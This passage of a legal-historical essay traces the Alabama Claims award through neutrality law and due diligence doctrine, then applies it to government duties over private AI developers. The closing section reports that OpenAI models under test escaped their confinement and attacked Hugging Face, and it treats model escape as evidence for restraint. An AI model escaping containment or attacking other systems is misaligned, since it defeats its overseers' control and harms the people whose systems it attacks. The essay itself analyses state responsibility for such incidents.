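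Palmer argued that Britain owed no interest. In private law, he said, a debtor pays interest because he has kept money whose amount was already fixed or has taken someone else's property. Britain had taken nothing from the shipowners, and nobody knew what it owed until the arbitrators decided. The United States had also caused some of the delay, because the Senate had rejected the Johnson-Clarendon Convention in 1869. On the American figures, three years' interest came to about $3 million.

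The Americans cited earlier awards of interest between states. In 1870 a British diplomat, Sir Edward Thornton, had awarded $100,740 against Brazil, including $45,077 in interest, over the Canada, an American whaling ship. Brazilian soldiers had stopped her crew from saving her after she ran aground on a reef. Palmer replied that Brazil's own soldiers had caused that loss and that Thornton had first established the ship's value. In the other examples, he said, a government had taken property or failed to pay a definite debt. He could find no case in which one state had paid interest on an uncertain claim for the acts of others.

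Palmer's distinction described the precedents accurately, but it was a weak reason to refuse interest. An owner who lost his ship in 1863 had gone without its value for ten years, whether or not Britain had gained from the loss. The arbitrators held that it was "just and reasonable to allow interest at a reasonable rate", but did not state the rate.

The arbitrators did not publish a breakdown of the $15.5 million. If they used the American interest rate and periods, the sum would include about $9.2 million for losses, or about $9.8 million if the rate was 6 per cent. Either figure is roughly two-thirds of the losses that the United States had claimed for the three ships.

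### Lost earnings and the cost of pursuit

The arbitrators unanimously refused to compensate owners for prospective earnings, because these depended on "future and uncertain contingencies". This mattered most to whaling owners, who had claimed for whales their crews had not yet caught. The claim for the whaler Isaac Howland's future earnings had risen from $53,075 to $196,158. Thornton had rejected the same kind of claim in the Canada case.

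Another reason to refuse these claims, which the arbitrators did not give, is that a whaling ship's market price already includes her expected catch, since buyers pay for what she may earn. An owner who recovered both the price of the ship and the whole future catch would be compensated twice for much of the same loss. This argument is weaker for a voyage that was almost over, when most of the oil was already on board, but the owners could claim for that oil as property.

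The United States also claimed the cost of pursuing the raiders with warships, usually given as about $7 million. The arbitrators rejected this claim by three votes to two, holding that the cost was not "properly distinguishable from the general expenses of the war". A navy at war has to pay its crews wherever it sends them, and a ship looking for the Alabama might also catch a blockade-runner. But the American government had sent some ships to distant seas only because the raiders were there, and the cost of those voyages was no harder to estimate than many private losses. The decision removed the largest direct claim that belonged to the American government rather than its citizens.

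### The size of the sum

The award came to about £3.2 million, between four and five per cent of the British government's annual spending. Britain could pay that easily, but it was about sixty times the price of the Alabama and more than fourteen times the figure usually given for what the Admiralty paid for both Laird rams. In 1869 Sumner had valued the destroyed ships and cargoes at about $15 million, so Britain paid roughly his estimate of the direct losses and nothing for the much larger indirect losses.

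Britain paid in September 1873, just within the twelve months. The money went to the American government, which had to decide how to distribute it. In 1874 Congress set up the Court of Commissioners of Alabama Claims to hear claims from people who had lost property to the raiders for which the tribunal had held Britain responsible. The court awarded a little over $9 million, including interest, which left several million dollars.

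The court was bound to have money left over because the arbitrators had counted losses that insurers had paid for, while Congress barred insurance companies from claiming unless their wartime losses exceeded the premiums they had collected for war risks. The surplus therefore does not prove that the arbitrators set the sum too high. At Geneva, Palmer had asked whether it was fair to reimburse insurers who had already covered their losses by charging enormous premiums. American counsel had denied that this should reduce what Britain owed, but Congress then used the same reasoning against the insurers.

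Claimants began lobbying for a share before the award. *1871 correspondence with barling and davis* shows that in September 1871 the New York agents Barling and Davis sent the lawyer William Crapo a claim from Willets & Co. for $91,570.84 in war premiums. After the award, letters in *1872 correspondence with barling and davis* show the agents planning to influence President Grant's message to Congress through a friend of one of Grant's closest friends.

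In 1882 Congress reopened the court and gave the remaining money to claimants the arbitrators had excluded. Owners who had lost ships to any Confederate cruiser could now claim, even where the tribunal had cleared Britain of responsibility. Merchants who had paid war-risk insurance premiums ranked behind the shipowners and recovered only part of what they had paid. Opponents in Congress called this bad faith, because the United States had accepted the tribunal's decision to exclude such losses. But Britain paid nothing more, and the tribunal had awarded the money to the United States as a whole without saying how the government should divide it.

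### Who bore the cost

British taxpayers paid the award eleven years after the Alabama left Liverpool. Laird Brothers, who built her, paid nothing to the United States and kept their earnings from the ship. The Foreign Enlistment Act had no provision for making a builder reimburse the government for such an award. After 1872, a shipbuilder considering a similar order therefore had no reason to fear the award unless it made his government stricter.

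The award gave governments a clearer incentive to police shipbuilders, because ministers could now weigh detaining a doubtful ship against the damages Britain had paid for letting one go. But those damages had been late and uncertain. The ministers responsible for the delay in 1862 had left office or died by the time of the award, and Britain had to pay only because it had agreed to arbitrate. Russell stopped the rams in 1863 because he feared an immediate war with the United States, not because he expected to pay damages. Britain was then still refusing to accept any liability for the Alabama.

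Excluding the indirect claims also gave neutral governments less reason to police shipbuilders, because Britain did not have to pay for the damage to American shipping as a whole. But Britain would not have stayed at Geneva if the tribunal had been free to make it pay for prolonging the war. In June 1872 the United States chose a binding judgment on its direct losses over an unlimited claim that nobody could enforce.

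## How the duty entered later law

Britain strengthened its neutrality law with a new Foreign Enlistment Act on 9 August 1870, nine months before the Treaty of Washington and two years before the award, so the award cannot have caused the change. The treaty's rules entered later law through a convention of 1907, which kept much of their content but dropped the phrase "due diligence". That phrase survived in other branches of international law.

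### Why Parliament acted in 1870

Russell accepted the principle behind a reform before the Alabama sailed. In March 1862 he agreed with Adams that a nation should not let "evil-disposed persons" break faith with its friends "merely from the inefficacy of their prohibitory policy". The US State Department quotes the letter in its memorandum on the Act. A year later Palmerston told the Commons that no outcry would make ministers propose a new law to please another government. He said he had some experience of such attempts, probably meaning the bill against foreign conspirators that followed French complaints and brought down his government in 1858.

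After the war Russell wrote that Britain could not go on making new laws "ad infinitum because new occasions arise", since it had modelled the 1819 Act on American law. Adams replied that the British Act had left out the sections Congress had first passed in 1817, which experience had shown to be the most effective at preventing offences. In November 1865 Russell again suggested that both countries revise their statutes. This time the United States refused, because it did not accept that its own law was equally weak.

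The Queen appointed a commission on the neutrality laws in January 1867, and it reported the next year. According to Hansard, Lord Stanley told the Commons in June 1868 that the government broadly agreed with the report but that trying to legislate then would be useless. A later bill gave way to other business. When France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, the Queen's proclamation of neutrality still had to rely on the old Act, and the government then hurried a new one through.

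Sir Robert Collier, by then Attorney General, introduced the second reading. Hansard records that he cited the Alexandra, the Laird rams and the commission's report, and said ministers would have been very much to blame if they had waited a single day after the war broke out. He said that ordinary care could not have stopped the Alabama under the law as it then stood. In 1862 he had advised the Americans that the customs collector had a duty to detain her under that law.

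Collier insisted that the bill was meant "to satisfy ourselves" and not to meet foreign demands. The American claims were still open, so he had reason not to admit that the old law had fallen short of Britain's duties. Another member, Staveley Hill, warned that a jealous belligerent would treat the bill as a textbook of those duties. But the Queen had asked the commission how to bring the law "into full conformity with our international obligations". Castlereagh, defending the 1819 Act, had also described stopping armed ships from leaving British ports as "a duty which we owe to Spain", as a speaker reminded the Commons in 1866 (Hansard).

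### The Acts of 1819 and 1870 compared

The table sets section 7 of the old Act, which The Gazette reprinted in 1866, beside UK Parliament's *Foreign Enlistment Act 1870*.

| Matter | Act of 1819 | Act of 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden work | Equipping, furnishing, fitting out or arming a ship | Building, agreeing to build, equipping or despatching a ship |
| State of mind | Intent, or knowingly helping | Intent, knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe |
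| Proof of the ship's purpose | Crown must prove it | Builder must disprove knowledge in certain cases |
| Detention on suspicion | No separate power | Minister may order it, and local officers must act on a report they believe |
| Search of a shipyard | No provision in section 7 | Minister may authorise anyone to enter and inquire |
| Wrongful detention | Ordinary claims for wrongful seizure | Treasury pays, and officers are protected |
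| Court for the ship | Revenue courts, where a jury might sit | Court of Admiralty, without a jury |

The word "builds" ended the dispute that had divided the judges over the Alexandra. Parliament also defined building as any act "towards or incidental to the construction of a ship", so an unfinished hull was enough. The definition of equipping covered tackle, provisions or anything else that fitted a ship for the sea or for naval service. After 1870 the law clearly covered a warship without guns, which Pollock had told the jury was outside the earlier Act.

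Every commissioner except William Vernon Harcourt had recommended the ban on building. Harcourt told the Commons that it would make the government responsible for every ship under construction in the country. He warned that foreign diplomats would press ministers to interfere and that foreign customers would abandon the yards on the Clyde and the Thames, which could build ironclads in wartime but cost the state nothing in peacetime. He would have banned only the despatch of the ship. Joseph Samuda, another critic, wanted no ship to leave without a certificate from the foreign secretary.

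Sir Roundell Palmer answered that it would be unjust to let a builder finish a ship and then forbid him to deliver her. He thought builders with suspicious contracts should show them to the government and ask whether to proceed. His argument is sound when the builder knows the risk, because an early ban keeps him from spending money on a ship he cannot sell. It is weaker when he has no reason for suspicion, although the Act required at least reasonable cause to believe that a belligerent would use the ship.

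Parliament exempted builders from the penalties if they had signed their contracts before the war, notified the government as soon as the Queen proclaimed neutrality, and gave security that the ship would stay until the war ended. The Confederates ordered the Alabama after the fighting had begun, so Lairds could not have used this exemption.

Section 9 applied when a state at war used a ship in its navy after ordering or paying for her, or after the builder had delivered her to that state or to someone he knew to be its agent. The builder then had to prove that he had not known she was intended for that use. This rule would have helped the Crown to prosecute Lairds after the Alabama began her cruise, but it could not have kept her in port, because the burden of proof shifted to the builder only once the state had used the ship.

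For keeping a ship in port, the important change was the power to detain. Under section 23 the process ran as follows:

1. A minister had to have "reasonable and probable cause" to believe that someone had built or equipped a ship illegally and was about to take her away.
2. He could issue a warrant, on which officers seized and searched her.
3. The owner could ask the Court of Admiralty to release her, but he had to show that she was lawful.
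4. If he failed, she stayed until the minister let her go, although the court could release her on security if the Crown was not seeking her forfeiture.
5. If the court found that there had been no reasonable cause, it could order the Treasury to pay the owner's costs and damages.

Section 24 went further than the commission had recommended. A customs officer who received and believed such a report had to detain the ship and inform the minister at once. On 21 July 1862, the collector at Liverpool sent William Passmore's sworn statement to London but left the ship free to sail. Under section 24, he would almost certainly have had to hold her while ministers considered the evidence, and he would not have faced a claim for damages. Section 23 would also have given Russell the legal basis he lacked when he stopped the Laird rams. Bravay, their owner on paper, would have had to explain his contract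 in court.

An honest owner who could not prove their case might lose months of trade and receive nothing, because the Treasury paid compensation only if the minister had acted without reasonable cause. This largely reversed the position in 1862, when the law protected builders so well that officials were afraid to act.

Parliament did not give the government power over ships that returned as warships. Section 32 exempted from forfeiture under the Act any foreign ship entitled to recognition as a commissioned vessel. Collier's bill had a clause barring illegally built ships from British ports, but he preferred to leave the matter to government regulations, and the Act omitted the clause. Harcourt said that Britain would have avoided its difficulties with the United States if it had excluded the Alabama. Two years later the Geneva tribunal went further and held that British authorities should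 have acted against her in any port she entered.

The 1870 Act remains on the statute book, although Parliament repealed its commencement section in 2008 (UK Parliament). In 1898 Britain applied its stricter policy to the United States, which had bought a cruiser and a torpedo boat from Brazil shortly before its war with Spain. According to *The Hague Convention Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1908), Britain forbade further construction of one and the departure of the other when the war began.

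### From due diligence to the means at a state's disposal

The second peace conference at The Hague adopted the three rules in altered form on 18 October 1907. Article 8 of its thirteenth convention (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*) keeps the structure of the first Washington rule. A neutral must try to prevent the fitting out or arming of a ship in its territory if it has reason to believe the ship will fight a friendly state. It must also try to stop the departure of a ship adapted for war "entirely or partly" in its territory.

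The main difference is how hard the neutral must try. In 1871 the two governments required "due diligence", whereas the delegates at The Hague required a government "to employ the means at its disposal". They used the same idea in Article 25, which requires a neutral to watch its ports and waters as closely as its means allow. They also dropped "equipping" from the list of acts to prevent and shortened "specially adapted" to "adapted".

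The convention's wording suggests why states wanted a new phrase. In the preamble, they said they wanted to narrow their "divergent views" on neutrality and prevent disputes. The drafting committee reported that the essential thing was for everyone to know where they stood and for there to be no surprises. Under the tribunal's formula, diligence in exact proportion to a belligerent's risks, a neutral could not know in advance how much it owed. Louis Renault, the committee's reporter, is usually cited for the view that the phrase "due diligence" had become notorious for its obscurity since Geneva. The Institute of International Law, a body of jurists, had already tried to revise the rules in 1875.

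Under the Geneva formula, a tribunal starts with the danger to the belligerent, while under Article 8 it starts with the neutral's own resources. If a raider is fitting out in a remote bay of a poor country with two customs boats, the government does its duty under Article 8 by using both boats properly, however great the danger to shipping. A rich country with a coastguard and a large navy would have to do much more. This standard is close to the British definition at Geneva and to the one Jefferson set in 1793.

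Article 8 does not settle whether a government's "means" include its legal powers. If they do, a state with a weak statute owes less, and Britain could have defended the Alabama's escape under such a rule. British counsel's wording at Geneva would have closed this gap because it also counted the means a neutral ought to have, but the Hague delegates did not adopt it. The preamble calls it desirable for states to issue detailed rules on neutrality but does not require them to pass an adequate law. Article 8 is easier to apply than the Washington rule, but it gives the injured state less protection against a neutral that has chosen to keep its legal powers weak.

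Other articles settled questions from the arbitration. The delegates adopted Britain's coaling rules of January 1862 almost unchanged. Article 9 allows a neutral to close its ports to a warship that has violated its neutrality, as Brazil did with the Alabama. But no article expressly includes the arbitrators' holding that a neutral must seize such a ship when she returns with a commission.

Under Article 28, the convention applied only if every belligerent was a party, so it did not apply to a war if even one belligerent had not joined. The United States joined in 1909 with a reservation, according to the National Security Archive's *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907), but Britain signed and never ratified.

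### Guns remain an ordinary cargo

Under Article 7, a neutral government need not stop exports to either side of arms, ammunition, or "anything which could be of use to an army or fleet". This preserved the practice Collier had explained to the Commons in 1870. He said that Belgium and Holland had supplied Russia with large quantities of arms during the Crimean War, and that Britain had not treated this as a breach of neutrality.

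Article 6 forbids a neutral state itself to supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or war material "in any manner, directly or indirectly". Governments had previously been less strict. In May 1872, while the arbitration was under way, an American Senate committee reported on whether the United States could sell munitions to the French government during the war with Prussia.

The distinction between ships and other arms is hard to justify by their effect. Robert Bourke told the Commons in 1870 that a man who delivered a thousand rifles infringed strict neutrality as much as one who built a ship. Professor Moore, in a passage quoted by *The Hague Convention Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*, agreed that private arms dealers take part in the hostilities, but held that their governments have no duty to prevent it. The practical reason for the distinction, which Bernard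 had already given, is that a government can watch a few shipyards more easily than every sale of rifles.

Under Articles 7 and 8, Britain would have had to try to keep the unarmed Alabama at Liverpool, but it could have let the Agrippina leave London with the Alabama's guns, since these were exports of arms. The Geneva arbitrators had treated the two voyages as one scheme, and the third Washington rule had required diligence "as to all persons" within the neutral's jurisdiction. Article 25, by contrast, covers only violations in a neutral's own ports and waters. A lawyer could still argue that a cargo reserved for one particular ship is part of fitting her out, but the fitting out happens outside the neutral's jurisdiction if the ships meet at sea.

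### A state's own law is no excuse

The arbitrators' refusal to accept Britain's weak 1819 Act as a defence had more influence than their definition of diligence. The United States had argued in its case that a neutral's duty to protect its soil was "independent of all interior or local law" (Office of the Historian). American counsel thought it absurd that a question of peace and war should leave ministers "floundering along in the flat morass" of the Act's language (Office of the Historian).

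Adams had made a narrower argument to Russell in September 1863, that Britain could not use a weak law as an excuse because the cabinet had called that law fully effective. The award's reasoning would also apply to a government that had never thought about its law, because the duty comes from international law and a state cannot reduce it by passing weak laws.

Later international law stated more generally that a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of its international obligations. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's world court, advised that a state could not rely on its own constitution to escape obligations to another state. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969, bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body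 of jurists, applied the principle to all international obligations in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 3, an act can be internationally wrongful even if it is lawful under the state's own law.

These texts draw on several sources, and tracing them all to the Geneva award would overstate its influence. The award is an early and clear application of the rule that a state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own law. A government may argue that its law permitted the act, or that its law gave officials no power to stop someone else from committing it. Britain made the second argument. The rule defeats that argument only if the state already had a duty to prevent the act, because without the duty there is no breach to excuse.

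Palmer told the Commons in 1870 that international law did not require a nation to legislate on neutrality, and that only Britain and the United States had done so. International judges have since made adequate law part of the duty. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that states must put in place a national system for the activities it was considering. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) says this includes legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, along with enough vigilance to make the system work. A government that tells such a court that it had no statute therefore comes close to admitting a breach.

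### The climate opinion of 2025

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what follows if they fail. The Court answered unanimously. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but courts and governments treat them as strong evidence of the law. Because most emissions come from private companies, the Court had to consider how far a state must control private parties, the question that had divided Britain and the United States in the Alabama dispute.

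The Assembly's request had mentioned a "duty of due diligence", but the Court treated due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has performed some other obligation, such as the duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment. Without such an obligation, a state cannot breach due diligence. The Court thus rejected several governments' argument that due diligence was a rule in its own right. The Washington rules had likewise named the acts a neutral had to prevent and then required diligence in preventing them.

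The Court said such an obligation requires a state to use "all the means at its disposal", a phrase from its 2010 judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. Delegates at The Hague had chosen this phrase to replace "due diligence", and it has now become part of that term's definition.

Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, explains that the standard of diligence becomes more demanding as the probability and seriousness of possible harm increase. This resembles the Geneva formula, but the Court settled a question the arbitrators had left open by counting the likelihood of a loss as well as its size. The Court called the diligence required for climate change "stringent", so under the Paris Agreement, for example, each party must do its utmost to make its national plan as ambitious as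 possible.

The Court also considered a state's resources, which the arbitrators had left out of their formula. A state with greater capabilities must do more, but a poorer one must still use whatever means it has, and neither may use limited means to justify undue delay. This solves part of the problem with the Hague wording, because a government cannot excuse itself simply by citing a lack of resources.

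The Court also held that states must actively seek scientific information about a risk, and that a tribunal should decide objectively what diligence requires, so a government does not judge its own care. Both findings are relevant to the customs officers at Liverpool, who in 1862 waited for the American consul to bring them proof.

The Court treated a failure to regulate private emitters as the state's own failure, so it did not need to attribute the emissions to the state. But climate damage comes from the combined emissions of many countries, whereas the arbitrators could trace the burning of each vessel to one ship. Foster notes that the Court only sketched how an injured state might prove causation. The opinion therefore gives more guidance on how carefully a state must act than on how much it would have to pay.

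### The dispute over cyberspace

A hacker in one country can attack a hospital in another through computers in a third, and the victim may never prove which government, if any, was behind it. Lawyers have turned to due diligence because it lets the victim complain that a state failed to stop the attack, and the victim need not prove that the state ordered it. But it is difficult to identify the obligation to which the standard applies.

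Governments have not agreed on whether states have a binding duty to prevent cyberattacks from their territory. A United Nations group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states "should not knowingly allow their territory" to be used for wrongful acts involving information technology, but called this a voluntary norm. The second Tallinn Manual (2017), a study by legal experts of the law on cyber operations, concluded that a binding rule already existed. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have since expressed doubts about such a rule, while the European Union called on all countries in April 2020 to exercise due diligence against attackers in their territory.

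Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, think this debate pays too much attention to the label. They argue that international law applies to computers by default, so no new rule is necessary, and that states already have four groups of protective duties:

- not to knowingly let others use their territory against the rights of other states, as the International Court held in 1949 in the Corfu Channel case, over mines in Albanian waters that had killed 44 British sailors
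- to prevent and remedy significant harm across borders, even from lawful activities
- to protect the human rights of people within their jurisdiction
- to ensure respect for the laws of war and take precautions against the effects of attacks.

Each duty carries its own version of reasonable care, which is why they call the result a patchwork.

Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, argues that states have not accepted a binding duty in cyberspace. He relies on the consensus reports in which governments chose the word "voluntary", and finds too little state practice, or belief among states that the law binds them, to make a customary rule. He thinks scholars who claim such a rule exists are describing the law they would like. He also reads the Corfu Channel case narrowly, as a ruling about ships' right to pass through coastal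 waters, and cites the Court's warning in its Srebrenica genocide judgment that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one instrument to another.

Both articles treat due diligence as a standard attached to other rules, as the Court did in 2025. They disagree about whether a general rule applies to a new field automatically or only once states have shown that they accept it there. The climate opinion partly supports each view. The Court found that the general duty to prevent environmental harm covers the climate system, which favours automatic application, but states had already generally agreed that it did. There is no similar agreement about cyber operations.

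The Corfu Channel principle is the strongest of these rules, because the Court described it as every state's obligation and did not confine it to the sea. But it covers only a state that knows what is happening. Kenny is more persuasive against a wider duty to monitor networks for unknown attacks, which the governments that doubt the rule have given no sign of accepting. The word "voluntary" supports his argument less than he suggests, since states can repeat as a voluntary norm something that an older rule already requires.

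The Alabama award matters little to either argument. Coco and de Souza Dias cite it in a footnote, with two later cases, to support their statement that due diligence grew out of arbitrations on the protection of foreigners abroad. The award does not fit that description, because it concerned a neutral's duties to a belligerent and ships that Confederate raiders had captured far from Britain. It does support their more general point that a state can be liable for careless omissions.

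Kenny uses the Alabama arbitration to show that due diligence needs a particular rule behind it, because the Treaty of Washington supplied the rules that the tribunal applied. This is accurate, and Britain's reservation in Article VI strengthens his point. He adds that states never accepted the arbitrators' interpretation of due diligence. The change of wording at The Hague supports him on the law of neutrality, but two years after his article the International Court adopted a standard for climate harm that, like the arbitrators' standard, rises with the risk.

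## How the award bears on private AI developers

Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train many of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write text and code, and can act as agents that carry out tasks online with little supervision. Governments do not usually own or direct these companies, but a model trained in one country can harm people in another. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, according to *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American. If the victim had been foreign, its government could have asked Washington, as Adams asked Russell, what officials had known about the danger and what they had done about it.

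### What writers on AI rely on

Writers on AI and international law seem to have made almost no use of the Geneva award. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, relies on a general duty of care and never mentions the Alabama. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Proposals for an international AI agency have borrowed from existing institutions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws on the bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering, and *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

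Lawyers have good reason to prefer newer authorities. The International Court of Justice has stated the general duty more directly, and its climate opinion, unlike the Alabama award, did not depend on a treaty written to settle one dispute. The Alabama record is still useful because its letters show how officials decided whether to stop a private manufacturer. But the award applies to AI only by analogy, and the duty itself must come from another source.

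### Why a government might answer for a private developer

According to Just Security's article, international law "arguably" requires states to try to prevent or reduce the harm that AI agents cause abroad to governments, companies and individuals, whether through malfunction or misuse. Since an agent's actions are not directly attributable to the state, an injured country would have to show that the host government had failed to take care. The host would then have to end the breach and repair the harm. If it refused, the injured country could go to an international court, impose countermeasures such as sanctions, or turn to the UN Security Council, which political divisions often paralyse.

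The award supports the main step in this argument, because Britain had to pay for its officials' failure to do enough to stop the Alabama, even though no British official built or commanded her. A government that uses an AI system in its own armed forces is in a different position, because its forces' conduct already counts as its own. Separate work, including *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, deals with that case.

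Druzin and colleagues argue that human rights law obliges states to protect life against private actors as well as officials. This gives the duty a basis in treaties that many states have already accepted. The argument is weaker for harm abroad, because a human rights treaty normally protects people within a state's own jurisdiction, and Just Security's article also calls its reach beyond the border arguable. The Geneva arbitrators did not face this problem. The Alabama burned ships thousands of miles from Liverpool, but Britain was liable because of what its officials had failed to do at home. The award is therefore closer than human rights law to the AI case when the harm occurs abroad.

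Existing international law also gives an injured country little basis for a claim against the developer itself. In business and human rights, the instruments addressed to companies are voluntary and only states have binding obligations, according to *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* (Gauld, 2025). Laird Brothers likewise owed the United States nothing under international law.

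Luo (2026) proposes that a government could perform its duty by regulating both AI developers and the companies that rent out computing power. These companies can identify their customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access in defined cases. Luo does not claim that they owe a duty of due diligence under international law, since that duty, where it exists, belongs to the state.

### Care that rises with the danger

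The argument for demanding great care over AI starts from the size of the possible loss. Druzin and colleagues concede that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause one this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They reason that because the risk is above zero and the harm would be irreversible, the precautionary principle forbids waiting for proof. They treat the principle as part of general international law, so it shapes what states must do to protect life.

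The argument's weakest point is the legal status of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact scope, and a state that doesn't accept it as binding can reject the conclusion. The Geneva formula of care "in exact proportion to the risks" offers a way to reach the same conclusion without the principle, although it comes from arbitrators interpreting a treaty between two countries.

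Either approach is hard to apply when probabilities are very small. Suppose officials think a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage abroad. The expected loss is $100 million, so spending $5 million on tests is plainly worthwhile. But delaying the release for three months might cost the developer $2 billion, twenty times the expected loss. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion, five times the cost of the delay. The decision depends on a probability that experts dispute, and if the feared loss is human extinction, almost any precaution passes the test.

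The approach that suits a suspicious ship also suits an AI model. A large possible loss can oblige a government to test models, question developers and watch for warning signs, even when the probability is unknown. Stopping a release would require some evidence about the particular model, such as a test in which it escaped its confinement. Governments would have to do less than Druzin and colleagues want, because a general fear about AI would not be enough to stop a release. They would not need proof of harm, though, since the Washington rules required only "reasonable ground to believe".

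Luo's framework adds the company's knowledge of the risk and its control over that risk, two factors missing from the arbitrators' formula. A government's demands on a company would scale with both, as well as with the severity and likelihood of harm. A company that rents out computers without knowing what its customers run would therefore face lighter duties than one that hosts a model it has been warned about.

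Chesterman cites the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists voluntarily agreed to contain gene-splicing experiments according to their estimated risk, and to defer some that they could not be sure of containing. Nearly all of them worked at public institutions and trusted one another to observe a moratorium. AI developers compete with one another, which Chesterman thinks makes any shared norm hard to monitor, let alone police. His comparison strengthens the case for putting the duty on governments.

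### Governments without licensing powers

The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has had little law on AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) put the country well behind many others in regulating AI and cybersecurity. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI standards, and California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in September 2024 (Druzin et al.). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that followed industry practice had become law. The federal government wants a national framework that would override differing state rules.

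Executive Order 14409 goes further in one respect. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models, including frontier models (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). This limits only section 3, so Congress could still create a licensing system and officials could use powers under other laws.

If a model released under this regime disabled a foreign port, Washington might answer that no official had the authority to block its release. Britain made that argument at Geneva and lost, but it had already accepted three written duties. The United States has signed nothing similar on AI, so its best defence would be that it had no duty to block the release, and it could argue this without mentioning the gap in its law.

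After an episode in 2026, it would be harder to believe a government that claimed it lacked the power to restrain a private AI developer. By mid-June the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026). The directive concerned access by foreign nationals. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, explained that Anthropic knew its users' locations but not their citizenship, so it could comply only by shutting the models off for everyone.

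Russell's detention of the Laird rams is the closest parallel to the directive. In both cases a government without a system for approving the product stopped a private company from delivering it. An injured state could cite the directive, as the Americans cited the rams, to show that the government had the means to act all along. Washington could reply, as Britain did, that a government may do more than the law requires without admitting that it must always do so. It could add that it had restricted who could use the models without judging whether the models would harm anyone abroad.

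### Where the comparison strains

The most serious difference between the Alabama case and AI is that Britain lost under rules it had accepted in a treaty, and no treaty sets comparable rules for AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the first binding treaty on AI, but its drafters deliberately kept its principles general, and Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address the risk of extinction. The lack of treaty rules would matter less if governments followed the Alabama procedure. Britain and the United States agreed on the Washington rules nine years after the ship sailed, and two countries could likewise write rules after an AI incident and submit to them. Britain did this partly because it feared that American yards would one day build raiders for its enemies. A country with leading AI companies might accept a rule for similar reasons if a rival's companies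 were catching up.

The arbitrators also applied the law of neutrality. According to *Mandatory Neutrality Law* (Tang, 2026), this law essentially governs how states behave during armed conflicts, whereas most harm from AI would occur in peacetime. Some writers doubt that it still binds states, either because the UN Charter's system of collective security displaced it or because states stopped following it. War created Britain's special duty to the two belligerents, but states also have a duty in peacetime not to let their territory be used against other states, as the International Court of Justice held in its case over the mines in the Corfu Channel.

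Even during a war, whether neutrality law helped the injured side would depend partly on where the AI model was running when it did the damage. Under the Hague convention of 1907, a neutral need not stop private exports of anything useful to an army or fleet. If a company in a neutral country sold a belligerent a copy of a model, the company's government could compare the sale to a cargo of rifles. If the company's own computers ran the agents that carried out an attack, the case would look more like a hostile expedition leaving port, which a neutral had to prevent.

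A model's purpose is not visible in the way a warship's was from her magazine and gun openings. Trager and colleagues define frontier AI partly by its general usefulness across many tasks. The award favours the host government on this point, because all five arbitrators cleared Britain over the Sea King, which left London as an ordinary merchant steamer and later became the Shenandoah. The skills that let a model break into a network can also defend one. The Bulletin reported that Hugging Face, while fighting off OpenAI's agents, found that another American company's model had too many safeguards to be useful and turned to a Chinese one. A government that treated every model with hacking skills as a warship would also have denied Hugging Face a tool for its defence.

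The better test for a model is what it can do. Developers and governments can test whether it can break into a system or help make a weapon, and the results can give officials the "reasonable ground" that a ship's structure once gave them. Officials would still have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to release. For a model useful to both attackers and defenders, they could limit who may use it, which port officials could not do with a ship.

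The buyer of a model may be easier to identify than the buyer of the Alabama was. The ship's builders kept quiet about Bulloch's role, and the rams belonged on paper to Monsieur Bravay. A company that hosts a model deals with its customers continuously and can keep records of them. Training a large model is also hard to hide because it requires thousands of specialised chips working together for months, as Llerena (2023) explains in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*. This gives officials something like a shipyard to inspect. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering AI agents so that an affected person can find out who was responsible and on what authority the agent acted. Ships already carried such papers in 1862, but the papers of Confederate ships often misstated their destinations.

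Copying makes AI models harder to control than ships. The Kearsarge stopped the Alabama by sinking her, but a model can exist in thousands of copies. Trager and colleagues note that using a trained model takes far less computing power than building one, that some developers publish their models openly, and that thieves might copy the rest. Once a model is public, its home government can do little about it. Release is therefore the equivalent of the ship's departure, and the duty to act should be strictest then. The same reasoning supports a duty on governments to make developers guard unreleased models against theft.

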